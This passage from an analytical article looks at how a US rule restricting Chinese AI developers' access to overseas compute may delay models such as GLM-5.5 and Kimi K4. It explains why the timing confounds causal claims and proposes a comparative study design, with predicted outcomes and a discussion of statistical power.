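Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. The Business Times reports that the model was behind schedule and that the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects 12 or more if it loses all overseas compute. A person familiar with its operations said capacity in China could not make up the shortfall and Kimi K4 might not appear until about mid-2027. Moonshot has also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

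Larger companies gave similar warnings. Tencent expects to train its models more slowly and update them later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, according to Hindustan Times. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head.

These statements are evidence that compute still limits Chinese developers, but they are forecasts, and several come from anonymous sources. Executives may also prefer to blame American policy for delays that have other causes. Alibaba has a further reason to emphasise the shortage, since it makes chips.

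Z.ai did report one efficiency gain. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company claims, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. Even if the claim is true, the rule cannot have caused the gain, because it had been in force for only four days.

### Why the autumn is not a clean experiment

The same timing problem affects GLM-5.5. Reuters reported the delay a week after the rule took effect, so the rule can hardly explain why Z.ai was already late. One of Reuters's sources partly blamed the delay on better safeguards against distillation. GLM-5.5 is also about four times as large as GLM-5.4, and projects of that size often run late. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) describes a delay from before the rule, which followed a failed attempt to train on Chinese chips.

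American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time as the government restricted remote access. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told the news agency AFP that together the two were a "total lockdown" in the short term, in a report carried by The Straits Times. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the total delay alone won't show which measure caused it.

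But the two measures should affect different stages of development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that limits on distillation would affect post-training first, and therefore the smaller releases between flagship models. Limits on remote access would mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind the flagships.

Several things will also delay or weaken the rule's effect. Some existing providers can continue without a new licence until February 2027, and the largest Chinese companies can probably draw on their stockpiles. Moonshot is looking for computing capacity in Europe, and an analyst quoted by Hindustan Times thinks middlemen could rent chips in Japan or Kazakhstan. Strong Chinese models in early 2027 would therefore not prove that the rule had failed.

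Other measures were introduced at the same time. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending servers to four of those countries, and on 30 November it announced that it had begun tracking where its chips are.

### A better study

A stronger study would compare developers that depended more on overseas chips before the rule with developers that depended on them less. Researchers would measure how much each group's results changed after the rule, then subtract one change from the other. This removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as newly published methods.

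Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed by Lin, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Anthropic accused Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai of distillation, so comparing Moonshot with Z.ai would hold exposure to the distillation crackdown roughly constant while varying exposure to the rule. Alibaba differs from Moonshot mainly in its stock of chips and other sources of income, so comparing those two could show how much such resources soften the impact.

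The researchers would have to classify the developers by their compute before the rule, not by what they managed to keep, because the most capable companies may also be the best at finding replacements. They should also publish their chosen outcomes before the February deadline:

- the best score on private tests at fixed dates and with fixed token budgets, whether or not the developer has released a new model;
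- the compute used for each flagship's pre-training run;
- the compute needed to reach a fixed score, as a measure of efficiency;
- the performance of base models, which have been through pre-training but not post-training, at predicting newly written text.

Base models would help to separate distillation from compute, since distillation contributes mainly to post-training. The competing explanations predict different results:

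| Explanation | Expected result after the rule takes full effect |
|---|---|
| The controls induce innovation | Exposed developers need less and less compute for a fixed score, and improve faster on this measure than the others |
| Existing efficiency was enough | Exposed developers lose compute but fall no further behind than the others |
| Rented compute closed the gap | Exposed developers train smaller flagships, and their base models fall behind |
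| Distillation closed the gap | Developers that relied on it fall behind after post-training, but their base models do not |
| Smuggled and stockpiled chips closed the gap | Developers with large stocks keep up at first and fall behind as their chips age |
| Published research and staff mobility closed the gap | The rule makes little difference, but all followers fall behind if American companies publish less |

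Only the first result would support the claim that the restrictions backfired, and only if the gain in efficiency exceeded the loss of compute.

The effect could be hard to detect. If the rule halved a developer's compute and effective compute grows 15x a year, the developer would fall about three months further behind, or 3.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 spanned 11 points. A tenfold cut in compute would lower the score by about 12 points, which would be much easier to detect.

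Researchers also have very few developers to compare. With four companies, two of them heavily exposed, chance would make the exposed pair the two worst performers one time in six. With eight companies, four of them exposed, chance would make those four the worst performers only one time in 70. Researchers would therefore need to include smaller Chinese developers, and developers in other countries that the rule doesn't cover.

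Even a larger study could underestimate the rule's effects, because the groups influence each other. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers for processors, which could leave fewer for Z.ai and DeepSeek and slow the comparison group too. If scarcity leads Moonshot to find a better method and publish the details, its rivals will copy the method and the difference in efficiency will disappear. Researchers could partly correct for this by recording which developer introduced each new method and how much compute it had at the time.
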